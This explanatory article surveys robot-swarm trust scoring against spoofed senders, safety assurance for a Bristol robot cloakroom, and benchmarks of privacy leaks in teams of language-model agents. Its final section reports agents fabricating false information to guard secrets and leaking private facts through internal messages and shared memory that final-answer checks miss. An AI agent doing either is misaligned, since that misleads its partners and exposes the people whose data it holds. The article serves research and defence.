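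In an earlier version, *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) stresses that confirming an agent's identity does not show that the agent can be trusted, since a hacked robot still has a valid digital key. But robots also transmit from physical locations, and a second location is harder for an attacker to fake than a second name.

Radio signals carry information about the direction they come from, so if messages from three supposed robots always arrive from the same direction, they probably come from one transmitter. In Stephanie Gil's laboratory at Harvard, one team of robots tries to agree on a heading while another sends messages under false names. Each honest robot analyses the incoming signals, gives every supposed sender a trust score and learns over time which senders to ignore. SoTA Letters' *Physical-Layer Trust*, by the swarm researcher Suet Lee, cites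 a 2017 system by Gil and others that similarly uses direction to check whether a sender is where it should be.

The scores can serve as weights in an average. Suppose the robot that measured 22 gives its own reading a weight of 1, the three honest neighbours 0.9 each, and the three false names 0.1 each. The weighted average is 26.7, compared with 50.9 without weights. It is still too high because the false reading is so large. If the robot ignores every sender with a score below 0.5, the average falls to 21.5.

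This evidence doesn't depend on a majority, so it can help even when false names outnumber real robots. But it is uncertain, because two honest robots in a line may seem to be one transmitter, and reflections from a wall can distort a signal's apparent direction. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025) emphasise this uncertainty, and their protocol includes a setting for how confident a robot is in its judgement of its neighbours.

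More messages improve the judgement if their errors are independent. If each check is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 checks is wrong about 2% of the time. But at ten messages a second, this takes ten seconds, which is too long when a collision is imminent. If a wall distorts every message in the same way, waiting for more messages doesn't help. Lee writes that researchers still need to investigate how robust such signals are on particular robots and whether the methods work on other systems.

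Robots also can't use signal direction to detect a single hacked robot that transmits under its own name, from its true position, and lies about what it sees. Gil and colleagues want robots to check such reports against their own camera, lidar and radar data, which works only for things within range. For things out of range, a robot could combine the methods. If the radio evidence shows that the three reports of 90 come from one transmitter, the robot can count them as one, drop its neighbours' highest and lowest reports as before, and arrive at 22.

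## A robot cloakroom in Bristol: arguing that a swarm is safe among people

A safety filter or a shared ledger deals with one kind of failure, but an operator who wants to put a swarm among the public has to show that the whole system is safe enough. Researchers at the University of Bristol have studied how to do this for a cloakroom. In their scenario, robots take visitors' jackets and bags at an event with 50 to 10,000 guests, store them and bring them back. Each robot is round and 25 centimetres across, and it drives under a small platform, called a carrier, and lifts it with whatever is on it.

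So far, the cloakroom is a laboratory arena less than four metres square.

### Six stages from a hazard to a safety case

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a process for arguing that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. They adapted it from the University of York's guidance for machine learning. They saw a need for it because existing standards for industrial and service robots cover robots one at a time, and none covers hazards that arise only in the group.

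In the first stage, engineers describe the robots, the building and the swarm's goal, and list the hazards. One hazard in the cloakroom is that robots block a critical path. The engineers also trace how a fault in one robot can affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm, though the researchers concede that this chain is hard to split into separate events.

The second stage turns the hazards into requirements that someone can measure. These are some of the examples for the cloakroom:

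| Type | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Performance | Less than one collision a day at over 0.5 m/s when nothing is broken |
| Adaptability | Fewer than 10% of the robots standing still outside the delivery area at any time |
| Human safety | Less than 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest, and less than 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a trained worker |
| Environment | Normal operation on floors that slope by up to 20 degrees |

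Hunt and Hauert's checklist had no such thresholds. Some of the requirements also apply when many robots are faulty, for example when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors. This is a useful precaution against common-cause failures.

However, a threshold can be too precise for any test to confirm. One threshold allows high-speed collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots cannot communicate. Researchers would have to count millions of collisions to detect such a small rise, but the swarm should have less than one a day.

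Other requirements concern the staff. A trained worker should monitor 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may ask for a worker's help at the same time. Such a limit seems sensible after the San Francisco blackout, but the requirement does not specify what a fifth robot with a problem should do while it waits.

In the third stage, the engineers decide what the tests must include, such as simulated communication faults and an equal number of runs in each environment. They also limit the information available to each robot. In the cloakroom, a robot can get data from another only within five metres. In the fourth stage, they write the rules for the individual robots and test whether the group does its task. In the fifth, they check the group against the safety requirements. In the last stage, they install the software on real robots, record how they expect reality to differ from the tests,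 and try the swarm in a controlled area where they can shut down all the robots at once.

At each stage, the engineers fill in a template that links claims about safety to the evidence for them. The six completed templates make up the assurance case. If a stage reveals a problem, the engineers go back to an earlier one. The researchers illustrate the stages with examples and leave a complete worked case for future work.

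### Keeping the fire exit clear

The hazard of the blocked path shows how the process works. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned it into a rule about two zones in an arena 3.7 metres square. No robot may enter the red zone, which measures 85 by 185 centimetres and lies in front of the fire exit. No more than one robot at a time may be in the amber zone, a strip 50 centimetres wide around the red zone.

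They tested this rule with five robots that had to collect three carriers. The robots wandered at random, avoided obstacles, and took any carrier they found to the opposite side of the arena. Their programs contained no instructions about the exit.

The researchers ran a simple simulation 1,000 times, then a detailed one with realistic physics ten times, and finally five trials with real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The figure for the simple simulation comes from a mathematical model they built from its data.

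| Test | Runs | Time with a robot in the red zone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | 14 s |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | 46 s |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 s |

The swarm broke the rule in every kind of test, and the violations lasted longer as the tests became more realistic. In the real trials, a robot was in front of the exit more than a third of the time. More than one robot was in the amber strip for 44 seconds on average, four times as long as in the detailed simulation.

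This was probably to be expected, because the red zone makes up 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were spread evenly and independently over the arena, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time (1 − 0.885⁵), or 91 of the 200 seconds. The real robots did slightly better, perhaps because they started on the far side.

The researchers also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a mathematical model can reach. If a rule fails, it produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. In the model of the simple simulation, a robot entered the red zone after 11 seconds.

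The model keeps the number of states manageable by counting how many robots are searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something, rather than following each robot. For 500 robots with six possible states, that leaves about 270 billion combinations instead of 10³⁸⁹. But the counts do not include where the robots are, so the researchers had to add data from the simulations on when a robot was near the exit.

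As a remedy, they propose a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and a rule that makes robots avoid it. They would then repeat all the tests.

### What each test can miss

The simple simulation assumes that robots detect every object correctly, and it removes carriers once they are delivered, so they never clutter the floor. The detailed simulation uses the same control code as the real robots and includes friction and sensor noise, but ten runs will probably miss a rare event, and there were even fewer real trials. The tracking cameras also sometimes lost the robots, for example when they drove under a carrier. Between 10% and 21% of the position data was missing, and one robot disappeared from the record for almost 23 seconds.

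The model checker is exhaustive only for its model. The researchers built that model from averaged runs, although a rule that applies "at any time" depends on the worst run. If a robot stood in front of the exit for all 200 seconds in one run out of 1,000, the average would rise by only 0.2 seconds. They also recorded only one position per second for the model, so a robot at its top speed of 2 metres per second could drive straight across the narrow side of the red zone between two recorded positions.

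None of this casts doubt on the violation, because a single bad run shows that a swarm breaks an absolute rule. The gaps will matter more when a redesigned swarm passes. Five clean trials would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation in up to 45% of runs.

We can also learn little about a large swarm from five robots. One stationary robot in a group of five violates the requirement that fewer than 10% stand still, but in a swarm of 100, nine could stand still in front of the fire exit without violating that requirement.

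Using the model checker, the researchers also found that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching, picking up or dropping off. They worry that this could lead to livelock (constant movement without progress), and they plan to put random time limits on avoidance.

The arena contained robots, carriers and walls, but no guests. A crowd would give the robots much more to avoid.

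### How much room a person needs

The usual sum for the distance between a robot and a person assumes that the person walks straight at the robot and does not react. If the person walks at speed *v*<sub>p</sub>, and a robot moving at *v*<sub>r</sub> takes *t*<sub>r</sub> seconds to react and another *t*<sub>s</sub> to stop at a steady rate, they need a distance of

*S* = *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>r</sub>*t*<sub>s</sub>/2,

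plus a margin for sensor error.

For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in a further 0.3. The person covers 0.80 metres in that half-second. The robot covers 0.20 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 while braking, which makes 1.15 metres in total. With the same reaction time and braking rate, other speeds give these distances:

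| Robot's speed | Person covers | Robot covers | Total before margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.44 m | 0.06 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.14 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.35 m | 1.15 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.28 m | 1.00 m | 2.28 m |

The person covers more than half the distance in every row, so slowing the robot helps mainly by making it stop sooner. When the robot moves at 1 metre per second, each extra second of delay in its reaction adds 2.6 metres to the distance.

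With these braking figures, the cloakroom's limit of 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest leaves plenty of room to stop. But the robot first has to detect the guest. Another requirement restricts the swarm to places where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. If a device sent its position once a second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could need up to 3.75 metres to stop, and this system would miss a guest who had left the device in a coat pocket. The devices would also give the swarm a record of where every guest had been.

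The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, such as an arm on an assembly line. Driverless warehouse trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

Many warehouses fence off the floor where the robots drive to keep people away from them. At Amazon, technicians who go inside wear a vest that signals their position, so that nearby robots slow down or take another route. The devices in the cloakroom work in much the same way, but it is easier to make sure that a few trained technicians wear a vest than that 10,000 guests carry a working device.

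The sum also covers only one robot and one person. If a fire alarm sends all the guests towards the exit, every robot near them will correctly stop and may then be in the way. The robots therefore have to stay out of the red zone before the alarm, because the rule that stops them near people could keep them there afterwards.

### Does trust follow reliability?

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that an autonomous system has to be safe and people have to see that it is. Experiments on how people judge swarms suggest that the second condition is hard to meet, because much of what makes a swarm safe is difficult to see.

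*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) used the cloakroom itself. In 20 trials, people with no experience of swarms interacted with robots that moved either in a grid or in a looser, adaptive way. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and tracked participants' eye movements. They concluded that performance and reliability mattered most for trust, while the style of movement affected how predictable the swarm seemed. But they kept performance the same for both styles, so the experiment did not directly compare a reliable swarm with an unreliable one.

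Pang and Liu (2020) did make such a comparison in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*. They paid 50 online volunteers to watch videos of six simulated drones, one of which had a weak motor that slowed it and pushed it sideways. Each drone normally copied the average movement of its neighbours, so the faulty one pulled the others off course. In the "repaired" videos, the drones gave less weight to neighbours with a low trust score, which limited the faulty drone's influence.

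The volunteers rated their trust from 1 to 5. In the first task, flying from one inspection area to another, the mean was 1.94 for the faulty group and 3.83 for the repaired one. In the second, an urgent diversion to a car accident, the means were 2.18 and 4.08. The repair also improved performance. In the first task, the group ended up 2 metres from its target instead of 20.6.

The volunteers' trust therefore depended on what they could see the group doing. But the drone with the weak motor was still flying in the repaired videos, and it could still have fallen on someone. Only 11% of volunteers in the first task and 17% in the second identified it from its own movement, although others noticed that something was wrong in its part of the group. On average, the volunteers rated finding it as close to "easy".

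People who supervise a swarm differ in how they respond to its performance. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated robot formation that searched for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably, and they also had to do subtraction problems. Before each session they answered a 14-question trust survey. During the search they reported whether their trust had risen or fallen, in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they went 45 seconds without a report.

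Williams and colleagues compared these reports with how fast the robots had recently been finding survivors. About 59% of the participants gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8%, only about four people, did the opposite. In the model for the 33%, better performance slightly lowers trust, so something else may have driven their answers.

A swarm's performance may be hard to see. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, found that people who could not clearly see how well a swarm was performing judged it by its physical characteristics instead. An earlier study, *Trust of humans in supervisory control of swarm robots* (2018), found a closer match between trust and performance when people only monitored the swarm. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, an online experiment, people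 were less willing to rely on a swarm with degraded robots, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. That caution could be useful, because a swarm that still finds its targets may be close to failing.

Well-founded trust can also make people less careful. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, gave 32 people swarms that differed in how reliable they were and how much they revealed about their workings. People who trusted a swarm more because it was reliable were worse at rejecting its mistakes, while those who trusted it more because it was transparent were better at rejecting them.

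Making a swarm more reliable can make the swarm and its supervisor less safe together if the supervisor starts to trust it and catches fewer mistakes. Suppose a swarm makes ten wrong recommendations in 100 and its supervisor catches eight, so two get through. If the swarm improves to five in 100 but the supervisor now catches only one, four get through.

These studies mostly measured whether people trusted the swarm to do its task well. Guests who got their coats back quickly would probably trust the cloakroom even if a robot were in front of the fire exit, because few of them would notice it.

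### Asking what else could go wrong

AERoS concentrates on safety, but Winfield and colleagues also want designers to consider harms such as lost privacy, unwanted deliveries and unequal access. Their method, ethical risk assessment, follows the British standard BS 8611, which lists 20 ethical hazards. A team lists the possible harms from single robots and from the whole swarm, rates each risk as high, medium or low, and proposes a remedy.

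Winfield and colleagues tried this on four imaginary swarms: courier robots, firefighting aircraft, floating pollution sensors and tiny robots that attack cancer cells inside the body. One risk is that the 30 firefighting aircraft put out a barbecue or a controlled burn. The researchers rate this risk as high and would have a person approve each intervention. That is reasonable for one fire, but if lightning starts dozens in an hour, the aircraft may have to queue for answers, as the robotaxis did in San Francisco.

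For the cancer robots, they want a "stop and clear" signal that a doctor could send if the treatment went wrong or the patient withdrew consent. Trillions of robots in a person's body would be much harder to recall than a hundred in a harbour.

Much of the proposal is about who makes decisions about the swarm. People affected by it, such as residents and regulators, would hear about the idea before anyone designs it, and they could reject it. Once the swarm was running, a governance board with an independent chair could see its operating data and demand changes. A board like this could, for example, insist on seeing how long robots had stood in front of the exit. The board would watch the swarm closely during an initial probation period and again after any serious accident.

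Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the assessment is subjective and may miss risks. The ratings are estimates of likelihood without numbers, so two teams could rate the same swarm differently and have no test to show which was right. Numerical requirements like those for the cloakroom would help with physical risks, but a threshold for a neighbourhood's loss of trust is harder to set.

### A good argument with weak evidence

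An assurance case can be well organised and still be wrong. The people who write one are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may be tempted to collect evidence in favour and overlook the rest. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

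Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 study that the choice of tests and test conditions can bias the evidence. They treat validation as a degree of confidence rather than a pass or a fail, and they hope to raise that confidence by comparing several kinds of test. They measured the robots' positions with an external camera system so that errors in the robots' own sensors could not distort the result.

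But agreement between tests is weaker evidence when they share the same weaknesses. The simulations and the real trials used the same layout and number of robots, and neither included guests. The model checker used data from the simulations, so its results were bound to agree with theirs to some extent. If the simulations had left out something important, such as guests who put bags down in front of the robots, the model would have left it out too.

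The cloakroom study has one advantage over the Nimrod's safety case, because it reports a failure. An outside team that earned credit for finding violations would be a stronger safeguard, especially once the robots have a rule about the exit and everyone involved hopes it works. The team could fill the arena with people, switch off the beacon or disable a robot's motors inside the red zone.

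## Language-model agents that must cooperate and keep secrets

The cloakroom's tracking devices would give its robots a record of where every guest had been. Teams of language-model agents often hold far more sensitive records, such as diagnoses, salaries and legal files, and they work by sending each other messages. Their most important constraint is protecting information, since they can't physically collide with people.

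A language model is a program that reads and writes text. It becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by searching a database or changing a calendar. In a typical team, a coordinator agent divides a task and sends each part to a worker agent, along with the information it needs. The workers use their tools and report back, and the coordinator combines their results into the final answer. In other teams, the agents write to each other directly. Many teams also have a shared memory, a store of notes that every agent can read.

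### Two calendars and a medical appointment

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet, and each has an agent that manages their calendar. Ana has dialysis on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, and Ben sees a psychiatrist on Tuesdays. If the agents exchange full calendars, they can find the best time immediately, but each agent then has the other person's medical information and may repeat it.

The agents need much less than that. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a scheduler may need to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Deleting the reason may not be enough, though. *MNC* (2026) notes that the remaining pattern of a schedule can reveal it, since three fixed mornings a week would suggest dialysis to anyone who knows how the treatment works.

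Revealing fewer free times protects Ana better, but the agents may then miss the only time that suits both people. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *CalBench*. In each of 90 tasks, five agents with private calendars had to arrange five meetings, each involving three of the agents. For comparison, the researchers ran simple fixed protocols without language models on the same tasks. Their leak score adds up |*b* − 0.5| over all time slots, where *b* is the probability that another agent assigns to a slot being busy. Each slot adds between 0, if the other agent knows nothing about it, and 0.5, if the other agent is certain.

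| Fixed protocol | Meetings arranged | Leak score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents send their costs for every slot | 100% | 12.4 |
| Agents reveal only whether a proposed slot works | 62% | 0.1 |
| Strictest privacy setting | 46% | 0 |

In tasks where moving any appointment carried the same penalty, the seven language models that Zou and colleagues tested arranged 77% to 93% of their meetings. The agents revealed when people were busy, but the researchers saw none reveal a private reason why. That is encouraging, but the reasons were irrelevant to the task, so the agents had little to gain by mentioning them.

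### Negotiations in which the secret matters

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test, with 200 negotiations among three to seven agents in which the private facts affect what each side can accept. In one scenario, seven agents must agree on an emergency plan before a hurricane hits a fictional state. The governor's agent has to hide that the state's emergency fund is nearly empty, and the National Guard's agent has to hide that three of its 15 rescue vehicles don't work.

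The agents have up to ten rounds to send messages and make, accept or reject proposals. They reach agreement only if all of them accept the same proposal. Juneja and colleagues ran two versions of each scenario once per model, one in which the instructions specified which facts were secret and one in which the agents had to work this out from the context. The researchers then used GPT-5 to rate whether a reader of each transcript could infer each private fact fully, partly or not at all.

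| Model | Private facts leaked, secrets specified | Private facts leaked, secrets not specified | Agreement reached, secrets not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% | 13.5% |

Explicit instructions reduced leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's leak rate with explicit instructions as 35.1%, but the detailed results show 25.0%. Most leaks were hints. With explicit instructions, a reader could fully infer 5% to 10.5% of the private facts.

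Because the agents rarely agreed, Juneja and colleagues also scored the last proposal by the share of the task's conditions it met. These scores tended to rise with leakage, which suggests a trade-off between completing the task and keeping secrets. But GPT-5 leaked the least and generally had the highest task scores, so a better model can apparently improve on both.

The leak rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary office work, because the scenarios were meant to tempt agents into revealing secrets. In the hurricane scenario, keeping the secret could also be more dangerous than revealing it, since the other agents might plan an evacuation around vehicles that can't be driven.

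MAGPIE has no runs without secrets, so it can't show how much secrecy contributed to the failed negotiations. In *PAC-BENCH*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without secrets in 100 two-agent scenarios. When GPT-5.1 started the conversation, the pair completed 81.8% of tasks without secrets and 71.3% with them, averaged over different partners. The drop was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two weaker models did slightly better with secrets than without.

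A pair of GPT-5.1 agents completed the task in 76% of scenarios, kept their secrets in 73%, and did both in 56%. That is close to the 55% (0.76 × 0.73) we would expect if the two outcomes were independent, so when this pair completed a task, that was almost no evidence that it had kept its secrets.

Some agents protected a secret by making up false information. In a sample the researchers examined, these fabrications accounted for 41% of task failures. As in the Brussels robot swarms, the partner then had false data, but here nobody had attacked the team and no sensor had failed.

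### What the final answer does not show

A company may check only its agents' final answer before a customer sees it. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how much such a check would miss. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents receive 29 sensitive facts but need only three for the task.

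Five models from 2024 did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of a coordinator and a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A run counted as a leak if even one unneeded fact appeared.

| Where the fact appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | none sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | none used | 46.7% |
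| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The teams' final answers contained fewer leaks than those of single agents, but more of their runs leaked somewhere. In 41.7% of team runs, a message or the memory contained a leak but the final answer did not. Since 68.9% of team runs leaked, a check of final answers alone would miss 61% of the runs that leaked (41.7/68.9). El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

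All five models leaked more often in messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, leaking in the final answer in 3.3% of its runs and in messages in 28.1%. GPT-4o leaked in the final answer in 17.2% of its runs and in messages in 76.8%.

Half of the scenarios included an attack, but the leak rates were almost the same in the half that didn't, at 26.6% for answers and 69.3% for messages. In a smaller test without attacks, which used teams built with four common software frameworks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. The researchers attribute this gap to the attacks in the main test, but their breakdown contradicts this. Some other difference in the set-up must have a large effect.

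Not every leak in this test would harm someone. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a leak whenever one of the two agents in the system gives the other more information than the task requires, even if no outsider ever sees it. They are concerned that each extra copy can end up in a log or reach someone who should not have it.

The rates also look high because each run contains so many facts. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, counted individual facts in conversations between two agents and found that models revealed only about 1% to 5% of the private ones. The two results are compatible. If each of 26 unneeded facts leaks independently with a probability of 4.4%, the chance that at least one leaks is

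1 − (1 − 0.044)²⁶ = 69%.

Real leaks are not independent, because an agent may forward a whole record at once. Sharma and colleagues also found that leakage rose up to threefold when a conversation grew from one turn to six, so teams that need long discussions may therefore leak more.

### How private facts travel

The easiest way for a coordinator to hand over part of a task is to forward everything it has. El Yagoubi and colleagues audited a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no sensitive data, but its message to another agent contained the patient's complete medical record. A restriction such as "for the doctor only" may be just a sentence in that record, so if the next agent leaves it out of a summary, the agent after that receives the diagnosis without the restriction.

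Agents have the most trouble withholding private information when it is attached to a fact the task needs or looks relevant itself. Gupta and colleagues tested a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent and found that it passed on only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task. But it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but weren't.

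Each agent added to a team is another possible recipient of private data. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 scenarios with teams of two to ten agents. The overall leak rate stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the rate at which private data reached agents outside the original pair rose from 0% in teams of two, which have no other agents, to as much as 52.2% in larger teams. The increase shows how a permitted disclosure can lead to a forbidden one. For example, Ana's agent may be allowed to tell the personnel department's agent about her dialysis, but that agent might then forward the information to one that books meeting rooms.

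### The newest models

Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace scenarios, running each scenario three times. In one type of task, agents decide whether a hospital patient can go home, using facts from a doctor, a physiotherapist and a social worker. The researchers labelled each fact by whether the task needs it and who may see it. Every task has a solution that reveals nothing private, and the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy.

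| Model and arrangement | Unneeded private facts passed on | Restricted facts that reached the wrong person | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent for everyone | 19.3% | not comparable | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, team with coordinator | 15.6% | 16.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, team without coordinator | 11.9% | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent for everyone | 40.3% | not comparable | 83.3% |
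| Claude Fable 5.1, team with coordinator | 18.1% | 13.0% | 71.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, team without coordinator | 11.4% | 10.2% | 71.1% |

In the teams, each person had an agent that could see only that person's information. This arrangement reduced leaks, largely because the agents shared less of everything, but it also reduced correct decisions. Successes fell by about half for GPT-6 Astra and by about a seventh for Claude Fable 5.1.

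Across all models and arrangements, between 80% and 100% of runs either leaked something or failed to collect a necessary fact. This standard is strict, because one missing fact counts as much as a published diagnosis. The leak rates in the table are also higher than for a typical single run, because a fact counts as leaked if it got out in any of the three runs. Even so, no combination of model and team came close to reliably collecting every necessary fact without leaking anything.

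Giving the agents memory helped them with the task but increased leaks overall. In teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents with both private and shared notes, the share of necessary facts that the agents collected rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. Their messages contained fewer leaks, but they wrote private facts into notes that everyone could read. The rate at which facts reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

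### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to instruct the agents to protect privacy, which helps somewhat. When Park and colleagues removed this instruction from their two-agent tests, the share of scenarios in which the agents kept their secrets fell by 14 percentage points. Asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not consistently help.

A filter on the final answer works well only against leaks in that answer. In one of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, it cut those leaks from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. Filters that check what agents pass on did more to prevent leaks. The researchers measured different things, so the rows of this table can't be ranked against each other.

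| Remedy | Leaks before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on messages and memory (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 31.5% to 2.4% | Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |
| PrivacyChecker, applied to a single agent's output (Gupta and colleagues) | 24.8% to 6% | Necessary facts collected fell from 97.0% to 77.9% |
| Removal of every private fact found (Ogundoyin and Ikram) | 96.7% to 28.3% | Only 20.5% of permitted sharing survived |
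| Removal only if the recipient may not see the fact (Ogundoyin and Ikram) | 96.7% to 29.3% | 94.1% of permitted sharing survived |

The filter in the first row achieved its favorable result with a list of exactly which facts each scenario allowed. In a real company, someone would have to write that list for every task. Task success fell much more, to between 35% and 65%, when El Yagoubi and colleagues used a cruder rule that stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data.

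The last two rows support checking the recipient, which stopped nearly as many leaks as removing everything and preserved far more useful sharing. Ogundoyin and Ikram did not report how this affected task success. They found that 95.5% of the remaining leaks happened because the filter failed to recognise a private fact in the text. If it had recognised them all, the leak rate would have been about 1.3%, so better detection is the obvious next step.

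If a person had to approve every message instead, a busy company's agents would soon be waiting for answers, as the robotaxis in San Francisco were. The teams in Gupta and colleagues' tests exchanged about 7 to 22 messages per task on average.

### Safe members and unsafe groups

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue more broadly that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Most of the leak experiments support this less than they seem to. In AgentLeak, for example, single agents leaked in 43.2% of runs, so the teams were made up of agents that were already unsafe.

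Agents can reveal a secret together even when each one obeys its rules. Suppose a personnel agent is allowed to say that one person in a department of four is on medical leave on Friday, and a calendar agent is allowed to name the three who will be at work. Anyone who receives both answers can identify the person on medical leave. Neither agent saw the other's answer, so neither could have noticed the problem. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite research by Patil and colleagues in which prompting agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such leaks.

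Preventing this requires tracking everything each recipient has learned. A central monitor could do that, but it would then hold all the private data in one place, which dividing the data among agents was supposed to avoid.

The problem should get harder as teams grow, but teams of a hundred or more agents working on a common task appear to be untested. The largest team in these experiments had ten members, and Zou and colleagues, who used five, leave larger groups to future work. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated 2,533 agents on a social network for 25 days, but they had no common task. An agent was more likely to reveal private information after another had done so (eight times as likely according to the paper's abstract, 5.1 times according to its introduction). Some of this may be due to the topic, since all agents are likely to share personal details in a thread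 where they introduce themselves.

A large team would need a very low leak rate per message to keep its secrets. If 100 agents each send one message, and each message has an independent 1% chance of leaking a private fact, there will be at least one leak in about 63% of tasks.
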